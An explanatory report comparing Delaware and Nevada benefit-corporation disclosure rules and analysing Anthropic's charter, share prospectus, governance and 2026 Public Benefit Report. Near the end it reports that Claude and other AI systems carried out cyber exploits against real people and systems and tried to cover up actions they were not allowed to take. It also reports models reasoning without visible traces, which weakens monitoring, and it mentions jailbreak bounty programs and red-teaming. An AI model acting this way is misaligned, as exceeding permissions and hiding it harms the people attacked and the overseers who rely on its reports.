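# What AI Developers Organized as Benefit Corporations Disclose About Their Public Benefits

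## What must a benefit corporation disclose, and to whom?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter and state law commit it to a public benefit as well as to its stockholders. Its directors must weigh other interests alongside those of the stockholders, and the company must report in some form on the benefit it promised. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, according to *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) by B Lab, the nonprofit that devised the form and campaigned for states to adopt it. Most states now have such a law. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, the 2025–2026 survey by New York University's Grunin Center, gives the count as 41 states in one place and 42 in another, plus the District of Columbia.

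Several developers of advanced AI are or have been benefit corporations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI Group, which makes ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A company can incorporate in a state where it has no office, and the state it chooses determines which reporting rules it must follow. Delaware and Nevada differ sharply on who can read the reports.

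### Neither an ordinary company nor a nonprofit

Founders create a company by filing a charter with a state. The charter, called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware and articles of incorporation in Nevada, sets the company's name, its purpose and the kinds of stock it can issue. Stockholders, who own that stock, normally elect the board of directors, which is responsible for how managers run the business.

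In an ordinary Delaware company, the directors work for the stockholders' benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-ads company craigslist, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote, as quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024). The same court ruled in April 2024 on a suit against Meta's board. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a summary by Meta's defence lawyers, says the ruling requires directors to maximize their own company's long-term value and gives them no duty to run it for the good of the stockholders' other investments or the wider economy.

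Lawyers disagree about how fixed that rule is. The judge in the Meta case, Vice Chancellor Laster, remarked that an ordinary company could also write a public purpose into its charter. His remark was not needed to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge thinks such an opt-out is unlikely, and one argument for his view is that PBCs would be pointless if any company could do the same without the label. J S Liptrap, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, sides with Laster and points out that British law offers more than one route to the same end. The dispute matters less for disclosure, because Delaware's reporting rule applies only to PBCs. An ordinary company with a public purpose in its charter would not have to report on it to anyone.

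A nonprofit has no stockholders to pay, and in exchange for its tax exemption it must let anyone inspect and copy its annual returns, as the IRS's *Public disclosure of exempt organizations filings* explains. A benefit corporation is not exempt and has no such duty. In February 2026, someone asked the programmer Simon Willison for Anthropic's equivalent of the mission statements that OpenAI's nonprofit had filed with the tax authorities over the years. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic has no yearly filing of that kind. The nearest thing was a folder of the company's charters, which a researcher named Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and shared online.

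B Lab warns that "public benefit corporation" can mean a nonprofit in New York and California. A benefit corporation also differs from a "B Corp", which is a business that holds a private certification from B Lab for meeting its standards for social and environmental performance. Cooperatives and limited liability companies can earn this certification too. It is optional for benefit corporations, including those in Delaware and Nevada. A company becomes a benefit corporation by filing with the state, and no official checks its performance before accepting the filing.

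### Delaware: a statement to stockholders

Delaware's rules are in eight short sections of its corporate statute, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code. Section 362 requires the company's charter to state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and to name in its purpose clause at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote. The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any good effect, or any reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

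Section 362 does not specify how precisely a company must describe its public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic, quotes the company's 2023 description: to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A purpose that broad leaves the board a lot of room to decide what counts as progress when it has to report.

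Section 365 then sets out the balancing duty. Directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. The section assigns no weights. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and free of personal conflict, and is not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. That is a lenient test. It also runs in favor of very few people. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a medical chatbot is plainly someone the company's conduct affects, so the directors have to take patients into account, but the balancing duty gives the patient no claim against a director who does it badly. (Stockholders can sue over the balance, if they own enough shares.)

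Section 366 covers reporting. Its lighter requirement is that a PBC identify itself as one in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. Section 364 requires the same label on stock certificates. According to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, the 2013 version of the law also required every PBC, "without exception", to include "public benefit corporation" or its initials in its name. That is now optional, but a company that leaves the label out generally has to tell the people who acquire its shares. An outsider can therefore do business with a PBC for years without learning that it is one. A company's status is also hard to look up; the Grunin Center's researchers could not find a comprehensive public list of Delaware's benefit corporations, although they expect the state to be one of the main hubs for them.

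The more demanding of the two requirements is that, at least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its specific public benefit and the best interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include four elements. To see how they fit together, suppose that an invented company, Marrowby AI, builds a medical assistant, and that its charter names the benefit of safe AI for patients in places with few doctors.

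1. The statement gives the objectives that the board has set. Marrowby's board might aim to have 300 rural clinics on its free version by the end of 2026, and to get an outside safety test before every release.
2. It gives the standards that the board has adopted for measuring progress. Here these could be a count of the clinics that use the product each month, and the share of releases that outside testers examined first.
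3. It gives objective facts, based on those standards, about how far the company met its objectives. Marrowby would report, say, 210 clinics, and tests before three releases out of four.
4. It gives an assessment of the company's success. The board might call those numbers good progress, or it might call them a failure on both counts.

The third element's requirement of "objective factual information" is the strongest part of the rule, since it should keep a company from filling the statement with good intentions. But the facts need only be based on the standards from the second element, which the board chooses. If Marrowby's board never adopts a standard for wrong diagnoses, section 366 does not clearly require the company to report them. The board may also change its standards between statements without explaining why. The section does not mention auditors or require the company to send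 a copy to a state office.

The four elements also do not require a board to describe the trade-offs it makes under the balancing duty. A board could comply in full without describing a single occasion on which revenue and the public benefit conflicted, or saying which it put first.

Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, criticized Delaware's reporting rule in the New York Times in 2024, when OpenAI was planning to become a PBC. According to Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024), he objected that Delaware companies report on their social impact only every two years and choose their own measurements, a much lower bar than annual audited financial reporting. B Lab has a stake in this because it offers companies a standard and a certification, but his description fits the statute. *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies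 Delaware's Status* (2020), from the law firm Goodwin, which has no such stake, similarly calls the law's provisions "less onerous" than those of many other states, where companies must publish a report every year.

A Delaware company can bind itself to more. Under section 366(c), its charter or its bylaws (the company's internal rules) may require any of the following:

- a statement more often than every two years;
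- publication of the statement;
- the use of a third-party standard, meaning a yardstick written by an outside body, or a periodic certification by an outsider.

Under the 2013 act, a company could delete such a promise from its charter only with the approval of two-thirds of the shares of each class, including non-voting shares. The current section 363 has no such requirement. In 2020, the legislature cut the vote for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC from two-thirds to a simple majority, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. The reporting rule has not changed in substance since 2013. The latest amendments to the corporate statute, in force since August 2026, deal with other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

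A PBC can publish more than the statute requires, as Anthropic did with its Public Benefit Report in October 2026. A company can also take on a duty to publish that does not come from corporate law. For example, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its for-profit arm would issue public reports every year.

### Nevada: an annual report on the company's website

Nevada also passed its law in 2013, but followed the pattern B Lab had promoted across the country. Chapter 78B of the state's statutes, the Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations*, gives every benefit corporation the same basic purpose, which is to create a general public benefit. This means the company's business must do a material amount of good for society and the environment considered together, as measured against a third-party standard. The company may add a specific public benefit to its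 articles, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge, but the general one still applies. xAI's stated purpose, as the Future of Life Institute records it, simply repeated the statutory definition.

Directors in Nevada must "consider" a list of interests, while directors in Delaware must "balance" them. The list covers shareholders, workers at the company and its suppliers, customers, the community and society, the local and global environment, the company's short- and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public purpose. No interest has priority unless the company has declared in its articles that a specific benefit does.

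Each year the company must deliver a benefit report to every shareholder. Most of the report is a narrative that explains how and why the company chose its third-party standard, what it did for the general public benefit and any specific benefit in its articles, how much of each benefit resulted, and what circumstances got in the way. The report must also assess the company's overall social and environmental performance under the standard. The company has to apply the standard in the same way as in earlier reports or explain the change, whereas Delaware's rule allows a company to change measures without saying so. It must disclose any connection with the organization behind the standard as well.

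The last required part, which has no counterpart in Delaware, is a statement of whether, in the board's opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit during the year. If it did, the board must describe how. A board can persuade itself that a failure was not material, but it must still answer yes or no in writing every year.

Under Chapter 78B, the organization that develops a third-party standard can have no material financial relationship with the company. Representatives of the businesses the standard measures, their industries and their trade associations may hold no more than a third of the seats on the organization's governing body, and these groups may not finance the organization to any material degree. It must take public comments for at least 30 days while developing the standard. The public must also be able to find out the criteria, the weight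 of each one, who controls revisions, and where the organization's money comes from.

These requirements cover the standard used for the assessment, not who carries it out. Under Nevada law, a company can assess itself, and the statute says that nobody outside has to audit or certify the assessment. When xAI's status became news, The Decoder, a technology site, incorrectly reported that the law required xAI to have an outsider assess it each year.

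A compulsory outside standard may not tell readers much about an AI developer. Nevada's Chapter 78B calls for a comprehensive standard for "overall corporate social and environmental performance", which suggests matters such as working conditions, suppliers and emissions. An AI company could plausibly score well on such a standard without anyone examining how its models behave. A Delaware board that chose its own measures carefully and kept to them might produce a more useful document on model safety than a Nevada company with a generic scorecard, but it might also choose measures that flatter the company. Nevada's law is better at preventing that than at producing useful reports on model safety.

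The company must send its benefit report to shareholders within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year, or together with any other annual report it sends them. It must also post all of its benefit reports on the public part of its website. A company without a website must give a free copy of its latest report to anyone who asks. The articles and bylaws cannot weaken these duties, because chapter 78B overrides any conflicting provision.

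The public version can contain less than the one shareholders receive, because the company may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The chapter does not define "proprietary", and an AI developer could read the word broadly, perhaps to cover the results of safety tests or the computing power behind a model. The 120-day deadline applies to delivery to shareholders, but the clause on posting has no deadline of its own.

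### The same facts in two states

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every two years | Every year |
| Audience | Stockholders | Shareholders and the public |
| Outside standard | Optional | Required, but with no outside audit |
| Publication | Only if the charter or bylaws require it | On the company's website, minus directors' pay and financial or proprietary information |

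Suppose Marrowby AI took on benefit corporation status at the start of 2026 and its fiscal year follows the calendar. By December it has 210 clinics, short of its goal of 300. It put out one of its four releases without outside testing, and for two weeks that version gave some patients the wrong dose of a common drug.

If Marrowby is a Nevada company whose articles name the same benefit, its shareholders should have the benefit report by April 30, 2027, and its website should carry a copy. The narrative must cover how far the company created its specific benefit and what hindered it, so it should discuss both the clinics and the untested release. The board must also give its opinion on whether the year amounted to a material failure. Marrowby could omit its revenue from the public copy, and probably the model's technical details, but it would have a much harder time arguing that the board's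 opinion was financial or proprietary information. Anyone could read that opinion on the website, including a nurse at one of the clinics, a reporter or a competitor.

If Marrowby is a Delaware company, its first statement could arrive as late as the end of 2027. It would go to the founders, the venture funds and any employees who hold stock. The clinics and patients would have no right under section 366 to see it, even though it has to address their interests. The wrong doses might not appear in it, since the board's two standards count clinics and tests but not errors. If Marrowby listed on a stock exchange, anyone could buy a share and, as a stockholder, be entitled to the next statement.

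A sentence in Marrowby's Delaware charter requiring an annual public statement would remove most of the difference. An outsider could check for it because the state keeps the charter and will supply a copy, as Stein-Perlman showed with Anthropic's. The same sentence in the bylaws would bind the company just as well, but companies do not file bylaws with the state, and a private company can keep them confidential.

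## What do Anthropic's charter and share prospectus say about its public benefit?

Anthropic's charter has named a specific public benefit since 2021, and the wording has changed once in the versions outsiders have seen. In the earliest version, which Willison quotes from the charters Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware, the company undertook to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. The change came no later than October 2023, when Morley and colleagues published an account of the company that used the new wording.

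Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but did not change the public benefit clause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on October 7, quotes the same public benefit.

### What the new wording changes

The 2021 wording named culture, society and technology, so a stockholder could have asked what Anthropic had done for each and expected an answer. The technology part was easy to satisfy, because a more capable model is almost by definition a technological improvement. The later wording drops the three areas and calls for a lasting benefit, which suits a company that worries about disasters. An AI system that improved culture and technology for ten years and then helped someone start an epidemic could have satisfied much of the 2021 clause, but it would plainly fail the later one.

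The drawback is that a report is due every two years, before anyone can observe the long-term effects. If Claude put many people out of work in 2027, the board could describe this as a stage on the way to a richer society, and no evidence available that year could refute it. This defense would have been a little harder to make under the 2021 wording, which had no explicit time horizon.

The change probably matters less in practice than either of these points suggests. Neither version specifies a quantity, a deadline, or a group of people who should benefit. The board decides those when it sets the objectives and standards for a stockholder statement, and it could set the same ones under either version. Both versions include the word "responsibly", which is the easiest part of the promise to test. An outsider can already do so, for instance by comparing what Anthropic does before releasing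 a model with what it said it would do.

### What outsiders could read before October 2026

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a public explanation of its structure from 2023, Anthropic wrote that the PBC form gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap.

As of October 7, 2026, loops listed two unpublished documents that bear on who controls Anthropic: the agreement that governs the Trust, and a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party. Outsiders knew the voting agreement existed because the charter refers to it. Its terms might oblige the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. According to loops, Anthropic might release both documents during its share offering, but should release them immediately.

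Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has produced any stockholder statements. If the two-year period started with the 2021 charter, Anthropic owed its stockholders one statement by about 2023 and another by about 2025. Its 2023 explanation discusses PBC status at some length but does not mention a statement. Willison, writing in February 2026, and loops, writing in October, do not mention one either. This does not show that Anthropic missed a deadline, because its stockholders at the time were founders, employees and private investors, and Delaware law did not require it to send the statements to anyone else.

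Section 366 allows Anthropic to put a duty to publish in its charter. Neither Willison nor loops reports such a clause, but neither was looking for one. Willison wanted the wording of the mission, and loops was writing about control of the company.

### The share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The registration document, Form S-1, includes the prospectus that buyers receive. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold shares at $83 each, raising about $91.6 billion before costs, and that they had begun trading on the Nasdaq exchange the day before.

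On the first page of the S-1, Anthropic tells buyers that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and that the balancing duty requires it to weigh their financial interests against the other two. The company's 2023 wording was weaker, saying that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance those interests. The S-1 is closer to the statute, which makes the balancing compulsory. The stronger verb may matter little to buyers, however, because the legal test for whether directors have balanced properly is as lenient as before. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, has the same passage.

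Like other prospectuses, Anthropic's includes a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy, so registration with the SEC does not mean that an official has checked any of this.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company will publish the report annually, which is more than Delaware law requires. But a foreword binds a company much less than its charter does. Anthropic could stop publishing after a year or two and still satisfy section 366 with a statement to its stockholders.

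The listing makes that fallback less private. Anthropic's stockholders now include anyone who bought some of the 1.1 billion shares in the offering, and a statement sent to all of them would reach reporters within hours. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that a listed company releases much more information because many people ask it questions and it wants investors' trust. That is plausible for revenue and costs, but it is less clear that investors will press for facts about the public benefit, except where a failure could cost them money.

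### The risk to investors

Anthropic's S-1 groups the risks of its governance structure under a separate heading. The main one is that directors of a PBC may lawfully turn down money. Gadinis illustrated this for Ortutay with Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of Twitter's worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public as well and refused, and the stockholders would then have lost the premium.

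Investors have little experience with PBCs of Anthropic's size. Ortutay names three listed PBCs, all far smaller: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told her that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

A second risk comes from giving an outside body power over the board for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026) counted only three for-profit companies that have ever had such a "mission guardian" with power to override investors, in an article on the Harvard Law paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. OpenAI's experience shows how the arrangement can go wrong. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later under pressure from employees and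 investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. Since they were supposed to guard the mission, the episode is at least as worrying for anyone who relies on such a body to protect the public as it is for investors.

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also warns investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have to list the complete failure of their charter's purpose as a business risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk and read the filing closely, still finds the warning too weak. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants credit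 for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the S-1 is a poor guide to how the board would handle a conflict between profit and the public benefit, since a company about to sell shares has a reason to make that conflict look small.

### Who oversees the reporting

Anthropic has divided control of its board between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's founders. Whoever controls the board decides what the company measures in its stockholder statements.

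The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It grew out of a committee that Anthropic wrote into its first investment documents in 2021. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. The Trust has the same legal purpose as Anthropic, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit and public benefit responsibly.

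Before the offering, the board had seven seats. The Trust elected four directors, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected one director. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since May 2026, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote.

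The offering changed this arrangement. In the S-1, Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders elect three more. The founders have the larger say in electing those three because a company they own together, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal. Ortutay reports that the founders should control that committee.

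Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic counts as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power over the board.

Suppose the three directors chosen by the Trust want Anthropic to adopt a new reporting standard, such as a yearly count of serious crimes committed with Claude's help, but the three directors elected by the other stockholders object that the number would mislead people. The seventh director, who holds the seat only because a committee that includes a founder agreed, would then decide. The trustees could replace their own three directors, but that would not give them a fourth vote. Gadinis told Ortutay more generally that the Trust cannot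 direct everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The employees' class of stock will carry votes only on certain matters. Class A holders, who bought shares in the offering, "may have little practical influence", according to another Reuters report, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

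The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The Trust looks to him like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Reuters reports that Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's own stock passes to someone else. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

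Until then, the Trust's clearest role in the reporting is the trustees' commentary at the end of the Public Benefit Report, which lets them disagree with the company in public. But loops notes that the Trust has no duty to make public filings of its own.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, eight days before it filed the S-1, Anthropic announced a second way to serve its public benefit. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed to give 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline.

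Anthropic says it already does some public-benefit work internally, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, because that work also has commercial value. The Fund is for activities without commercial value. Anthropic mentions large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, perhaps workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. It has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

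The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The company does not mention that the Fund, unlike a charity, does not have to make its tax returns public. While the shares stay in the Fund, they remain within Anthropic, so nobody outside the company has received anything yet.

The announcement did not give the baseline, set a minimum amount to give away each year, or say who would choose the recipients or when stockholders would vote. Anthropic promised more detail on the Fund's structure and governance in the coming months.

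The S-1 filled some of these gaps. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a small site that discloses it is built with Claude, compares the S-1 with the earlier announcement and quotes the relevant passages. The baseline is the public offering price. The test uses the share price instead of the company's value, the measure in the announcement. This is stricter because a company can raise its total value just by selling new shares. The share price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above the milestone.

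The offering was priced at $83, so the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75, and about $280. Under the rule as filed in October, the first addition could not come before April 2027, even if the shares had traded above $124.50 from the first day. The board can also decline to add anything, however high the price goes.

The board decides who receives money from the Fund until it approves a governance structure for the Fund. The Fund's shares are Class N stock, which normally has no vote, so they give the Fund's future beneficiaries no say in how Anthropic is run.

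### What the 5% is worth

The Fund's value depends on the share price and number of shares used to calculate it. Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offering price.

| Basis | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round, May 2026 | 5% of $965 billion | $48.25 billion |
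| Public offering, November 2026 | 5% of $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| Shares actually contributed, at the offering price | 846,840,960 × $83 | $70.3 billion |

The first two rows are based on the assumptions that each valuation covers every share, including those that employees could still acquire through options and similar awards, and that the Fund holds exactly 5% of that total. The last row requires only the number of shares, which Token Runner quotes from the S-1. The last figure is lower than the second because Anthropic fixed the contribution at 5% of its shares as of June 30, 2026, and then sold about 1.4 billion new ones in the offering and a private sale to business partners. If nothing else has changed the total, the Fund now holds between 4.4% and 4.6% of the company. All three figures are paper values that do not account for tax or the likely fall in the share price if the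 Fund tried to sell a large block quickly.

Even at the lowest figure, the Fund would be enormous by the standards of philanthropy. Anthropic said that a larger share, roughly 20% of its stock, would go to the public good, but only the 5% was new in October. The rest consists of the founders' earlier pledge to give away 80% of their holdings and an existing program in which the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. About half of the staff take part in that program.

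It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the 5%. Anthropic reports in the S-1 that it has already contributed the shares, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote there. A web search and a news search on December 6, 2026 found no report of one either. A vote may still have taken place, because Anthropic was private until November 19, and stockholders of a private Delaware company can approve a measure in writing, without a meeting or public notice. The company's lawyers may also have decided that it did not need a vote after all.

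## What does Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report contain?

Anthropic published its 2026 Public Benefit Report, subtitled "Taking stock of our progress toward our charter", in October, the same month it filed its S-1. The report opens with a foreword by Daniela Amodei, the only individual author named on the contents page, followed by an introduction. The next section, "Our assessment", fills about a dozen pages and has one chapter for each of five goals that Anthropic calls pillars. The first two chapters, on safety, are three pages each, and the other three are two pages each. Commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust starts on page 17 and an appendix on page 19.

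Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* is public, but its PDF failed to open in early December 2026, and a search engine's copy broke off partway through the foreword. This section therefore draws only on the contents page, most of the foreword, and the web page that presents the report. It makes no claims about the introduction, the five chapters, the trustees' commentary or the appendix, which were not examined. Other Anthropic documents contain facts that are relevant to the pillars, which the chapters may or may not use.

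### The figures in the foreword

In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made "significant progress" toward its charter and that she wouldn't expect anyone "to take that on faith". She promises a definition of success and "concrete proof", then gives examples that vary widely in how much they prove.

One way to sort disclosures about public benefits is into activities, outcomes and effects. Suppose a fictional company, Marrowby AI, signs up 210 rural clinics, which then make fewer wrong diagnoses. Signing up the clinics is an activity, and the drop in wrong diagnoses is an outcome. The drop is an effect of Marrowby's product only to the extent that it would not have happened without the product. If the clinics also hired more doctors that year, for example, wrong diagnoses might have fallen anyway.

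The most impressive number in the foreword is a count of security flaws. With Claude's help, people defending computer systems found over 33,000 flaws of high or critical severity in popular programs. The count measures a very productive activity, but not the activity's effect. A flaw stops being dangerous once someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and Daniela Amodei doesn't give the number of fixes written or installed. She writes that the defenders found the flaws before attackers could exploit them. This is closer to a claim about effect, but it is hard to establish because attackers rarely disclose the flaws they know about.

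An earlier count, reported in TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was 10,000 critical flaws found in a month by Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a powerful model for securing their software. The two numbers cannot be compared directly, since the larger one includes less severe flaws and covers a period that the foreword does not specify. To estimate the effect, Anthropic would need to know how many of the flaws defenders would have found over the same months with their existing tools or a rival's model. That share could easily be small, but it can't be determined from the total alone.

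In one example from Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, asked Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that over 6,000 women had attended prenatal appointments, but health workers were present at only 1,762 births. The second figure is a count of attended births, not of births that Claude made safer. The comparison is worrying because it suggests that health workers attended fewer than three births in ten, but that assumes every woman in the first group had given birth by then and the registers captured all the attended births. Some of the women may still have been pregnant, and others may have gone to a hospital that the registers did not cover.

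The activity is building the dashboards, and the outcome is that staff know about a gap, which Daniela Amodei says the team is still investigating and addressing. An effect on mothers would show up in a later figure, such as the share of attended births a year on, compared with similar clinics without dashboards. The same dashboards flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and the benefit, better planning for future surges, is also still to come. Both facts were already in the registers, and a person with a spreadsheet could have found them. But staff in a busy clinic might not have had the time, which may be the best argument that Claude made a difference.

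The strongest example comes from an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report in under an hour, down from up to a full day. This is an outcome because it compares the same task before and after, and the office could contradict the figure if it were wrong. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because "up to a full day" describes the slowest case, not the usual one. The foreword also doesn't say whether faster reports got staff or supplies to patients any sooner. Vaccine experts also used Claude to compare proposals for vaccine candidates "in a fraction of the time", a similar claim but without numbers.

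In the drug-design example, Claude designed new protein binders, which are small proteins built to latch onto a target, as many medicines do. A specialist usually needs weeks or months per target, but Daniela Amodei does not say how long Claude took or how many of its designs worked in a test. She does limit the claim by noting that this is an early step in making a drug.

Finally, Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers don't show whether they got it. A few users' stories do describe outcomes, each for one person. A lawyer in India who had been afraid of Shakespeare started reading *Hamlet*, and a worker in Colombia cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Because Anthropic picked these stories from such a large pool, they can show that a benefit is possible, but not that it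 is common.

All of these examples are benefits of using Claude. None describes a harm or a failure by Anthropic, and none concerns the safety of Claude itself, which is the subject of the first pillar.

### The first pillar and Delaware's four elements

The first pillar's title, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved," states a goal. Like the other four titles, it is in the present tense, so someone who glances at the web page could take it for an announcement. Anthropic introduces the list by saying that the report takes stock of what the company is doing "and of the work ahead". The sentence under the title describes the world Anthropic wants: "Powerful AI can be developed and deployed without severe, irreversible harms."

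Delaware requires the stockholder statement to contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The first pillar is a plausible objective, although it has no date. It doesn't cover severe harms that people can reverse, such as a week-long outage of a hospital network. It also requires only that safe development be possible, so it would still be met if one company knew how to build AI safely and another made no effort to. That failure would fall under the second pillar. Delaware also requires the board to set the objectives, but the web page and the foreword attribute the goals to an unspecified "we", which might mean the board or the management.

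A useful comparison for standards is a much narrower goal that Anthropic has already retired. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal about red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic was already paying outsiders for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. For its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, it aimed to build an internal method that would match or beat the combined efforts of those outsiders, who numbered in the hundreds. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the test was a written report comparing the two sets of findings.

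Anthropic declared the goal complete as of October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the reward programs it ran against its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. The goal has an objective, a way to measure it, factual results and an assessment of success, which is everything Delaware law requires. However, the goal also named chemical weapons, while the reward programs in the comparison concerned biological ones. Readers can notice this mismatch only because Anthropic continues to display a goal's original wording after retiring it, which section 366 would not require.

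The drawbacks are that Anthropic assessed its own performance and that the goal covers only a small part of the pillar. Better red-teaming helps against people who misuse Claude but does little about the possibility that Claude does harmful things nobody asked for.

The published facts on that second problem are not encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about Anthropic's research into what goes on inside its models, lists "notable instances of unwanted behavior" by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions the models were not allowed to take. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters because reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving.

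A company would find it awkward to leave facts like these out of an account of the first pillar, but Delaware law would require them only if the board's standards covered them. How a company classifies an incident matters just as much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. If the cause was a mistake in setting up a test, better procedures can fix it, but if the cause was misaligned goals, the break-ins are direct evidence against the claim that anyone has solved the technical problems of safety. Under a standard that counted "incidents caused by misalignment," the total would therefore depend on which description the company chose, even if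 no one misstated a fact.

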